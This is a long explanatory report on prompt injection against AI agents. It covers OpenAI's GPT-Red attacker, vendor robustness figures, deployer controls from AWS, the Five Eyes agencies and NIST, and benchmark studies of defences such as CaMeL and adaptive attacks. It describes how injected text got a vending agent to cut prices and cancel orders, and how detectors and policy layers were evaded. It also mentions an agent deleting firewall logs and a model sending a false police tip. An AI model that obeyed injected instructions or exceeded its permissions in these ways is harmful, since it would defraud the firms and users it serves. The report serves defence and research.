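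*GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a much larger effort. An attacking model, also called GPT-Red, trains alongside a varied group of defending models. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as a web page banner or a tool's output, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when its injection works, and the defenders earn one when they resist the injection and still finish the user's task. If they didn't have to finish the task, a defender could succeed by refusing to touch email at all. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, its mid-2026 model family.

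GPT-Red is a strong attacker. It was tested on scenarios recreated from an earlier attack contest, which differed from those in its training. It found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

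The training seems to have helped against the attacks it covered, though all the measurements are OpenAI's own. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injection called "fake chain-of-thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that it succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the newer family. It also reports that Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and that the training did not reduce the model's normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

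SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, however, that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to hide instructions in images. A model trained against GPT-Red learns little about attacks that GPT-Red can't produce, so later models may be vulnerable to them unless human testers fill the gaps.

The vending machine also illustrates a drawback of protecting every agent through one model. An attacker with a close enough copy of an agent can practice attacks on it in private, and many firms run agents on the same few models. A wording that works on one accounts assistant may therefore work on a thousand others until the vendor finds it.

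### Marking text and catching attacks

Developers can also help the model recognise outside text. The harness might put an email between tags. It might also alter the email itself, for instance by inserting an unusual symbol between the words, so that even the middle of a long email looks different from an instruction. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. These marks make injection harder, though the model may still ignore them.

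Attack detectors are usually classifiers, models that sort what they receive into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Developers can place them at several points:

- An input classifier, trained on known injections, checks an email before the agent reads it.
- An output classifier checks the reply or tool call that the agent produces.
- An activation classifier checks the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes the text, and looks for patterns that tend to accompany an attack.

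An attacker can reword an email endlessly, but every version has to push the model towards the same action, and this may leave a recognisable trace in the model's internals. A detector that looks for this trace needs access to those internals, which a firm renting a model from a vendor doesn't have. Some developers also use a detector that reads the agent's written reasoning for signs that an injection has influenced it.

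Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 give some idea of how much such safeguards add. According to VentureBeat, attackers who had 200 attempts at an agent that operates a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. That is a real improvement, but the success rate is still too high for the accounts assistant. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts with no safeguards on, so the agent's setting mattered far more than the safeguards.

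### What the vendors report about their newest models

Vendors publish their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The most useful figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs contests in which people attack AI agents and builds a benchmark from some of the attacks. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for Astra on 1,810 Gray Swan attacks and on OpenAI's internal tests. Where the attacker gets 15 attempts, the rate in the table is the estimated chance that at least one succeeds.

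| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's results | 1 | Unclear | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's results | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, Anthropic's results | 15 | Unclear | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, OpenAI's results | 15 | Unclear | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, OpenAI's results | 15 | On | 8.5% |
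| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test | 1 (average) | Unclear | 0.21% |

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both companies' results with the same number of attempts, but its rate is 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other, so the tests must differ in their attacks or settings. Opus 5 beats Sol by a wider margin than Astra does, which suggests that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra, but confirming this would require testing both under the same conditions.

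The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are a reason for caution about internal tests. OpenAI trained Sol against GPT-Red and reported that it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier on its hardest test of direct injection. Yet on Gray Swan's indirect attacks, in results reproduced by Schneier on Security, Sol's failure rate was 20.0%, barely better than the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Training against one attacker's direct injections may not protect a model from other people's indirect attacks. Astra, which OpenAI trained by taking the GPT-Red approach further, did much better than Sol on the Gray Swan attacks. That is better evidence for training, although Astra was tested with its safeguards on, which may account for some of the improvement.

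Resistance has improved quickly over the past year. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Opus 4.5 was ahead of its competitors at the time. The attacks have probably changed since, but a fall from 33.6% with ten attempts to 2.0% with fifteen is too large to dismiss.

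Anthropic's best result is for browser agents. Attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result doesn't fully support the headline, because attackers with a 2% chance of success in each scenario would still fail in all 129 about 7% of the time. The result is also for Anthropic's own software, so another company's agent on the same model may not do as well.

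Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026). But Anthropic also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow at least some malicious instructions. Cheaper models matter too, because many agents run on them. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress with Claude Haiku 5.5, whereas the smaller GPT-5.6 models were less robust than Sol. A developer who picks a model by price may therefore get much less protection than the vendor advertises for its best model.

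Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced its models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Progress isn't guaranteed from one release to the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted when both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A jailbreak is a user's attempt to talk a model out of its own rules, so this doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection. But resistance to both comes largely from training, and training that improves a model in other ways can evidently weaken that resistance.

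### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

No vendor's figures amount to a guarantee, and David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has argued that none ever will. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which he published in December 2025, disputes a comparison that many security professionals make between the two attacks. SQL injection is an old attack through web forms, which programmers prevented by sending commands and data to the database separately.

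That fix isn't available for a language model, which predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C argues that detectors, training and marking all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. He advises buyers to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection, and adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

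His worry comes partly from the history of SQL injection. The technique dates from the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, once databases had become a core part of many websites and few of the sites had defences. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and he fears a similar wave of attacks.

The argument explains well why vendors can't offer certainty, but it doesn't establish how low the attack success rate can go. Human clerks have no separate channel for instructions either, and firms still let them open invoices. The better results of 2026 don't refute David C, who counts marking among the ways to make attacks harder. He differs from the strongest supporters of training in wanting designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. He likes a rule that came out of a discussion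 between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An accounts assistant that had just read a stranger's invoice could then do only what the firm would let a stranger do. That would be very safe, but it would also stop most of the work the firm bought the assistant to do.

OpenAI conceded in the same month that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved, and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

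OpenAI replies that an incomplete defence can still be worth having. If the vendor finds new attacks before criminals do, trains the model against them and adds safeguards around it, each successful attack takes more work to develop and stops working sooner. This should deter a fraudster who sends the same hidden paragraph to ten thousand accounts departments, hoping for a few small payments. It is less reassuring for a firm whose data or bank balance would be worth months of an attacker's effort.

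OpenAI also advises users to take precautions instead of depending on the model alone. It recommends reading confirmation requests carefully and avoiding broad instructions, such as asking the agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed. It also recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't require an account. This last precaution applies the principle of least privilege, and it works even if an attacker completely fools the model.

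## The case for controls added by the organisation that runs the agent

A firm that buys an accounts assistant can decide which logins to give it, which computers it may contact, and which requests the firm's ledger and mail server will accept, even though the firm can't rewrite the assistant's harness or retrain its model. Many practitioners want an agent's security to depend mainly on these controls, because the firm can enforce them without trusting the model.

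In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse and three colleagues at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, published guidance along these lines with Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. The guidance is for companies that already have agents running or in development. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes their rule that "The model is never the control". If the assistant's standing instructions forbid it to change bank details, for example, the firm should not count that instruction as a security measure, because a stranger's text may override it.

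AWS made a similar argument to NIST. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes a "security box", a set of deterministic controls outside the agent that all its dealings with the outside world must pass through. AWS sells the parts of such a box, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but most of the parts are older than language models and available elsewhere.

### From the login to the log

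The firm should start by giving the assistant its own identity. If the assistant uses a clerk's login, the ledger's log will show her name beside the stranger's change, and the firm can't cut off the assistant without locking her out too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys. They also want firms to keep a register of agents and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it.

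A register of agents matters because employees connect them without telling anyone. According to Help Net Security, IBM research from 2025 found that organisations with a lot of ungoverned "shadow AI" paid $670,000 more per breach on average, though these organisations may also be careless in other ways. However, giving an agent a separate identity doesn't stop the invoice fraud.

Short-lived credentials help against theft. The Five Eyes agencies advise replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is complete. If the assistant's mail token lasts fifteen minutes, a thief has to use it quickly or steal another. AWS can also narrow the agent's usual permissions by attaching a policy to a temporary credential, so that a credential for looking up one supplier needn't work for anything else. None of this protects the firm from a hidden instruction that the assistant follows while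 its credential is valid.

Rittenhouse and Johnson next limit what the agent can retrieve. If a clerk can't open a record through the normal software, the assistant working for her shouldn't be able to fetch it either. The firm's existing access system applies her permissions to the query and filters the results before they reach the model. If a stranger tricked the assistant into fetching every supplier's bank details, he would get only those of the suppliers the clerk handles, though in a small firm that may be all of them. If an assistant processes invoices as they arrive, with no clerk present, somebody also has to decide whose permissions apply.

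The most important control, in Rittenhouse and Johnson's view, is a policy engine that checks each tool call and refuses it unless a rule allows it. This combines Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults with their complete mediation. The engine is ordinary code, and it has to inspect the details of a call as well as the name of the tool. For the accounts assistant, the rules might work like this:

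| Tool call that the model requests | The firm's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Harlow Paper in the ledger | Allow for suppliers the clerk handles | Runs |
| Change Harlow Paper's account in the ledger | None | Refused |
| Draft a payment to the stranger's account | Allow if the account matches the ledger | Refused |
| Email bank details to the stranger | Allow if the address is in the ledger | Refused |
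| Email other suppliers' bank details to Harlow Paper | Allow if the address is in the ledger | Runs |

The last row is a leak. The tool and the address are both permitted, but the engine doesn't detect that the message contains other suppliers' details. Information-flow control would catch this because its labels travel with the data, but it needs access to the agent's internals. theCUBE Research's *Black Hat 2026* says more generally that an agent with proper authorisation can still take a risky action. Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA, a software trade group, told NIST that agents' switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult.

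Checking every call also avoids a mistake described by the Five Eyes agencies. In their example, a firm grants a customer support agent broad access at startup, and the agent keeps relying on that decision. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling tool can then use sensitive account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Limits on outgoing traffic close some of the remaining routes. If the assistant's computer can contact only the mail server, the ledger and the scanning service, the assistant can't leak data by loading an image from a stranger's website. It can still leak data by email, so Rittenhouse and Johnson add filters that remove personal information from outgoing data. Such a filter might catch a bank account number in its usual format but miss the same number written out in words.

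Finally, the firm should log every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, and keep backups that the agent's credentials can't access. It may be unable to do all of this with an agent it has bought. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security company executive, points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor keeps the record of its steps and the firm has only the logs of its own systems, such as the ledger and the mail server. He considers those logs better evidence than the agent's account of itself, and wants firms to keep them for longer. Longer retention helps when an incident is discovered late. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police.

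### Human approval and its limits

Rittenhouse and Johnson send every high-impact action to a person, however confident the system is that the action is safe. Low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high. The Five Eyes agencies add that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

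People approve carelessly when they have too much to approve. *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, contrasts a reviewer who checks 10 outputs a day, and can push back, with one who faces 100,000 and "approves whatever arrives". The numbers are illustrative rather than measured. AWS adds that requiring approval for every action shifts the liability to people "placed in a position to fail". The clerk can't investigate three hundred drafts every evening, so the firm should use fixed rules for the routine cases and save her attention for the rest, such as phoning four suppliers a month about new bank details.

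A product manager at Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, argues in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that firms should demand cryptographic proof that a particular person approved a high-stakes action. A thief with the assistant's credentials then couldn't approve his own payments. But the proof shows only that the clerk used her key, and she may not have read the request.

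AWS hopes to reduce the number of approvals over time. The firm records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record is good for one type of operation, the firm switches from approving those operations beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and eventually lets the agent do them alone. AWS would keep some limits permanently because certain actions have unacceptable consequences.

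A clerk who approves everything will produce a record of perfect agreement, so the firm has to give more weight to the outcomes than to her decisions. Even good outcomes are little evidence that the assistant can withstand an attack, because it may have handled five thousand honest invoices correctly without ever receiving a forged one. The firm would learn more by sending it some forgeries, and AWS recommends regular attack tests on agents in use.

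### Containing an agent that acts faster than people

Once the firm suspects a breach, Rittenhouse and Johnson want it to act on four layers at once:

- revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions;
- block its outgoing traffic;
- disable its tools and freeze its state;
- restrict access to data and log in more detail.

Freezing the accounts assistant's state preserves any poisoned note in its memory for the investigators. The firm also has to hold the payments the assistant drafted before it stopped, since the clerk could still release them that evening. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that disconnecting one computer may not be enough when an agent has access to several connected services. They also noted that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and logins may not reveal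 a prompt injection.

Agents can finish an attack before anyone reads the alert. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring "attack surface minutes", or how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Help Net Security observes that agents act in milliseconds, which suggests how much faster containment has to be. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports the same concern from the workshop and says NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide.

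One answer is a circuit breaker, which suspends an agent automatically when its behaviour crosses a threshold. The firm might stop the assistant after three refused attempts to change the ledger within a minute. But a stranger could send hostile invoices to trip the breaker and halt the firm's invoice processing. Subtler thresholds require a record of normal behaviour. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules, so those agents run without tuned rules in the meantime.

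The policy engine doesn't have this problem, because it refuses a call before the call runs. Speed also matters less where the firm can reverse an action. A draft payment waits until the evening, which gives the security team some hours to cancel it, but an email full of bank details is sent within a second and can't be taken back.

### The Five Eyes guide

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Five Eyes agencies published in May 2026, recommends almost all of these controls and many others. But the agencies don't yet consider them sufficient. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, or whether the firm could drop the process altogether.

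The agencies group the risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from excessive access, as with a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's. Design and configuration risks include the support agent's start-up permissions. Behaviour risks arise when agents do harm with access they legitimately hold. In the agencies' example, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider isn't one of the IT staff allowed to delete them. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, as when one agent accepts another's false output or chooses a malicious tool with a familiar name. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to trace what caused an action.

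An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it adopts agents, including strong authentication, an isolated environment, permissions limited to exact resources and times, credentials that expire, and incident plans that staff have practised. Most of this is demanding but familiar. The agencies also want organisations to use only components that the owner "fully understands", which is much harder for the buyer of a finished agent, who probably can't claim to understand the model or the harness.

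The accounts assistant handles bank details and drafts payments, so its job is sensitive and not low-risk. A firm that followed the advice might let an agent sort general enquiries from the public but keep it away from the ledger.

However, many organisations have already gone further than the guide advises. Its introduction acknowledges that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities". Later chapters explain how to handle high-stakes actions, by requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve, so the guide seems to be written partly for readers who won't follow its main advice.

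Other evidence for the reply is weaker. AWS's *Agentic security* reports that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and only 10% govern it, but these figures cover AI of every kind and don't show how many agents do sensitive work. Yubico's product manager says firms that keep agents on low-value tasks are sharply reducing their returns, but his company sells a product that would let agents do more. AWS argues that rapid adoption confirms that the benefits outweigh the risks in many domains. Adoption shows that firms expect benefits, but if only one organisation in ten governs its AI, most have probably not weighed the risks very carefully.

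*Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST's request for information, warns that without mature frameworks, adoption may stall because firms are too cautious or continue unchecked until a serious breach. The Five Eyes agencies' advice risks stalling adoption, which they accept for now. That seems right for a firm that lacks the prerequisites in the appendix, but it is harder to defend for one that has them, gives its agent narrow permissions and can reverse the agent's mistakes.

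### What NIST heard

In January 2026, NIST asked industry and researchers how to secure agents. It published an analysis of their answers in May as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

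*Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's independent digest of the more than 80 substantive filings, reports that commenters most often wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Several commenters, including Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum, called for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. The Forum's support carries some weight because its members might prefer customers to believe that the model is enough. Other recommendations match the commenters' products more closely. For example, Okta, which sells identity management, asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities".

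The filings differed more on how to apply these ideas. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, wants each agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It considers containers, a lighter form of isolation, too weak because they share the core of the host's operating system. ACT, a trade association for app makers, warned that guidance written for large companies, which can afford elaborate controls, could shut out small developers. Commenters also disagreed on how new the problem is. AWS says the security response needn't start from scratch. In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, Mackoul (2026) calls the problem in many ways "fundamentally different" from past challenges.

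Trade associations mostly asked for voluntary guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, argued that blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security. CCIA's members would have to follow any such rules, so NIST had reason to treat this argument as a negotiating position as well as a prediction.

### Permissions that come with the product

Controls added by the deployer work best when the agent can run with narrow permissions, which some agents can't. Suppose the accounts assistant uses a single login that can read mail, edit the ledger and draft payments. The firm can either refuse to install it or grant all that access and try to limit the damage by other means.

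AWS News' *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (2026) concludes that a firm can narrow permissions call by call for an agent whose code it controls, but can set only an overall maximum for one it can only configure. In the hosted set-up it describes, the permissions of an agent's role apply to everything the agent does, and no setting can narrow them for a single call. To do that, the agent's code has to request a separate temporary credential. If the firm could only configure the accounts assistant, the assistant would hold its full ledger access even while its model was reading a stranger's invoice, when it needs that access least.

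When a vendor hosts the agent, the firm may also be unable to place its policy engine between the model and the tools. The firm then has to enforce its rules at the ledger and the mail server, which works only if the ledger can allow lookups and refuse changes to bank details.

Developers have their own reasons to ask for too much access. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Security for AI Building Not Security for AI Buildings*, a practitioner admits starting projects with full administrator access and narrowing it later. An agent developer who never narrows it passes the excess access on to every customer. A buyer has most influence before signing the contract, and the Five Eyes agencies suggest that operators consult their guide's design advice when choosing an agent.

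So the line between security "built in" and security "added later" is less clear than the rival views suggest, because the developer has to design the agent to support each control, whichever company ends up owning it. A clerk can approve payments only if the developer separated drafting a payment from sending it. Retrieval limits require a search tool that passes on the clerk's identity, and freezing an agent's state requires a harness that can save it. TechNet (2026), another trade group, places least-privilege access in the layer of tools and orchestration, which the agent developer usually builds, and sandboxing in the deployment layer.

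The deployer also makes design decisions. If the firm decides before installation that no software may change bank details without a phone call to the supplier, it has built that protection into its own payment system. The rule would still work if the firm switched to another vendor's assistant or went back to using a clerk.

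## Which defences hold against an attacker who adapts, and what they cost

Supporters of architectural defences, model training and added controls disagree about whether a defence still works once the attacker knows about it, and how much useful work it prevents. Researchers can measure both, but many published figures are weak evidence on either because they come from fixed lists of attacks and fairly easy tasks.

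### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Most of the figures come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced a year before Debenedetti's work on CaMeL. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank, with about 70 tools in total. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants hostile text where a stranger could plausibly write it, such as in the body of an email. The bank's 16 tasks and nine attacker goals make 144 pairs, and the four settings together have 97 tasks and 629 pairs. By 2026 the benchmark had over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

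After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailboxes and accounts to see what the agent did. A language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection as the agent. The benchmark produces three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
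- Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

The attack success rate means little without the other two. An agent that refuses every request scores zero, and a weak model may look safe because it can't carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The rate also averages over very different cases. Against GPT-4o, one standard attack succeeded in 92% of the Slack pairs but never achieved one of the travel goals.

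The scoring code can also make mistakes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports one successful attack on its defence, in which the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for, but it quoted a review that mentioned the hotel the attacker wanted, and the code counted that mention as a successful attack.

The original study also tested a simple restriction, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside data and loses access to the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the study's pairs of tasks and attacks. For example, an assistant drafting a payment for its user still has the tool it would need to draft one for an attacker.

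### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

CaMeL writes its plan before the agent reads any outside text. On this benchmark, with OpenAI's o3 model, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. That excludes text that merely misleads the user, such as a false summary, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes these figures from the CaMeL paper. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 67% instead of 77%, probably from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

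CaMeL nearly triples the cost of running the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it uses 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median task, the most of any defence the paper compares. The paper also reports that a simple filter that cleans up tool outputs gave similar or better security on AgentDojo, though this may be due more to the benchmark's fixed attacks than to the filter's strength.

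Other teams have found a larger loss of useful work. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on all 629 pairs. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 31.0% of tasks under attack and 29.9% without one. The paper presents a rival system, also called SecureClaw, which completed 56.6% under attack, and it had to run CaMeL through an adapter that may have lowered CaMeL's score. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Banking is probably a hard case because such policies restrict payments, but comparing utility figures still requires knowing whether the policies were on.

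Setting up CaMeL also takes work, because somebody must describe exactly what every tool returns. The privileged model needs this information to write a program that handles each tool's results before it has seen any, and the standard tool descriptions in AgentDojo don't include it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the extra documentation "a modest, one-time augmentation", which seems fair for an accounts assistant with four or five tools but less so for one connected to everything a company uses. Somebody must also write the security policies. Published results cover token use and task completion much better than the hours spent writing policies, though those hours may be the largest cost for a small firm.

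A developer who borrows only part of CaMeL's design may get none of its protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" check on agents that run typed commands on a computer. The check kept the idea of a policy fixed in advance but dropped the special interpreter and the quarantined model. Across five models, with 200 cases each, any reduction in successful attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptation, so it is worth asking a vendor which parts of the design a product "based on CaMeL" includes.

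### Harder tasks

AgentDojo also makes defences that hold an agent to a plan look better than they are. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan after it sees something new. Costa and colleagues count seven data-dependent tasks in the banking setting alone, so the two teams must be using different criteria. On either count, most of the benchmark suits an agent that plans everything first.

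Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning. Each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the shopper to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. None of the ten defences they tested did well enough for real use, in their judgement:

- CaMeL and other defences that depend on the first plan lost much of their usefulness.
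- Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, lost usefulness because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools.
- Some detectors couldn't tell helpful instructions from hostile ones, and the agents they protected completed almost nothing.
- Marking outside text left the agent useful but did little to stop attacks.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. The same instruction to delete a file can be a user's clean-up request or a stranger's sabotage. A defence that checks only the wording has to block both or allow both. To tell them apart, it must also check who wrote the instruction and whether it serves the user's task.

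Agents that operate a whole computer are even harder to plan for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to this work, and its plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls on AgentDojo. The plans are longer largely because they must cover in advance whatever the screen might show.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who moves second

A fixed test measures how well a defence resists attacks that were written without it in mind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences by letting the attacker study each one first, then using the attack most likely to beat it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

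In every attack, the attacker proposes some wordings, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, revises the most promising, and repeats. The team ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods, which were the least reliable, use the model's internal numbers to estimate which changes of wording would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores. Search keeps the best wordings and has a language model vary them. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

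The creators of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. In the team's own runs of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting, which marks outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after it. The published figure for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, was 2%. Adaptive attacks changed the picture:

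| Type of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
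| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The hidden tests depend on attackers not knowing how they work. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they must have come from the data, and MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that doesn't trigger those calls during the second run.

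People did better than the automated methods. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because detectors stop some careless attacks.

The study gave its attackers advantages that a criminal may lack. They had plenty of computing power, and those who attacked the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. Someone who emails invoices to an accounts assistant usually learns only whether the money arrives. But a criminal could practise on a copy of the detector if its maker has published it.

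The results are strong evidence against detectors and against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but weaker evidence about the newest models. Nasr and colleagues note that the training that produced real robustness in image-recognition models generated new attacks throughout, which is roughly how OpenAI now uses GPT-Red. The low attack success rates that vendors report for the newest models may therefore reflect a real improvement, but the Gray Swan tests behind them allowed only 15 attempts, far fewer than a patient attacker could make. The 12 defences included no architecture like CaMeL's, so the study does not show whether deterministic controls would fail in the same way.

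### An adaptive attack on a policy layer

Narisetty and colleagues, of LaunchSafe Research, complain that the original evaluations of CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems rely mostly on fixed tests, as did those of the 12 broken defences. They then attacked one of these systems, Progent, which works much like a deployer's policy engine. Progent's check is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as tool results come in.

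Their adaptive attack targets that rule-writing model. It presents the malicious action as a routine step that someone has already approved, to get the model to add it to the rules. They tested the attack on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, and ran everything three times.

| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
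|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

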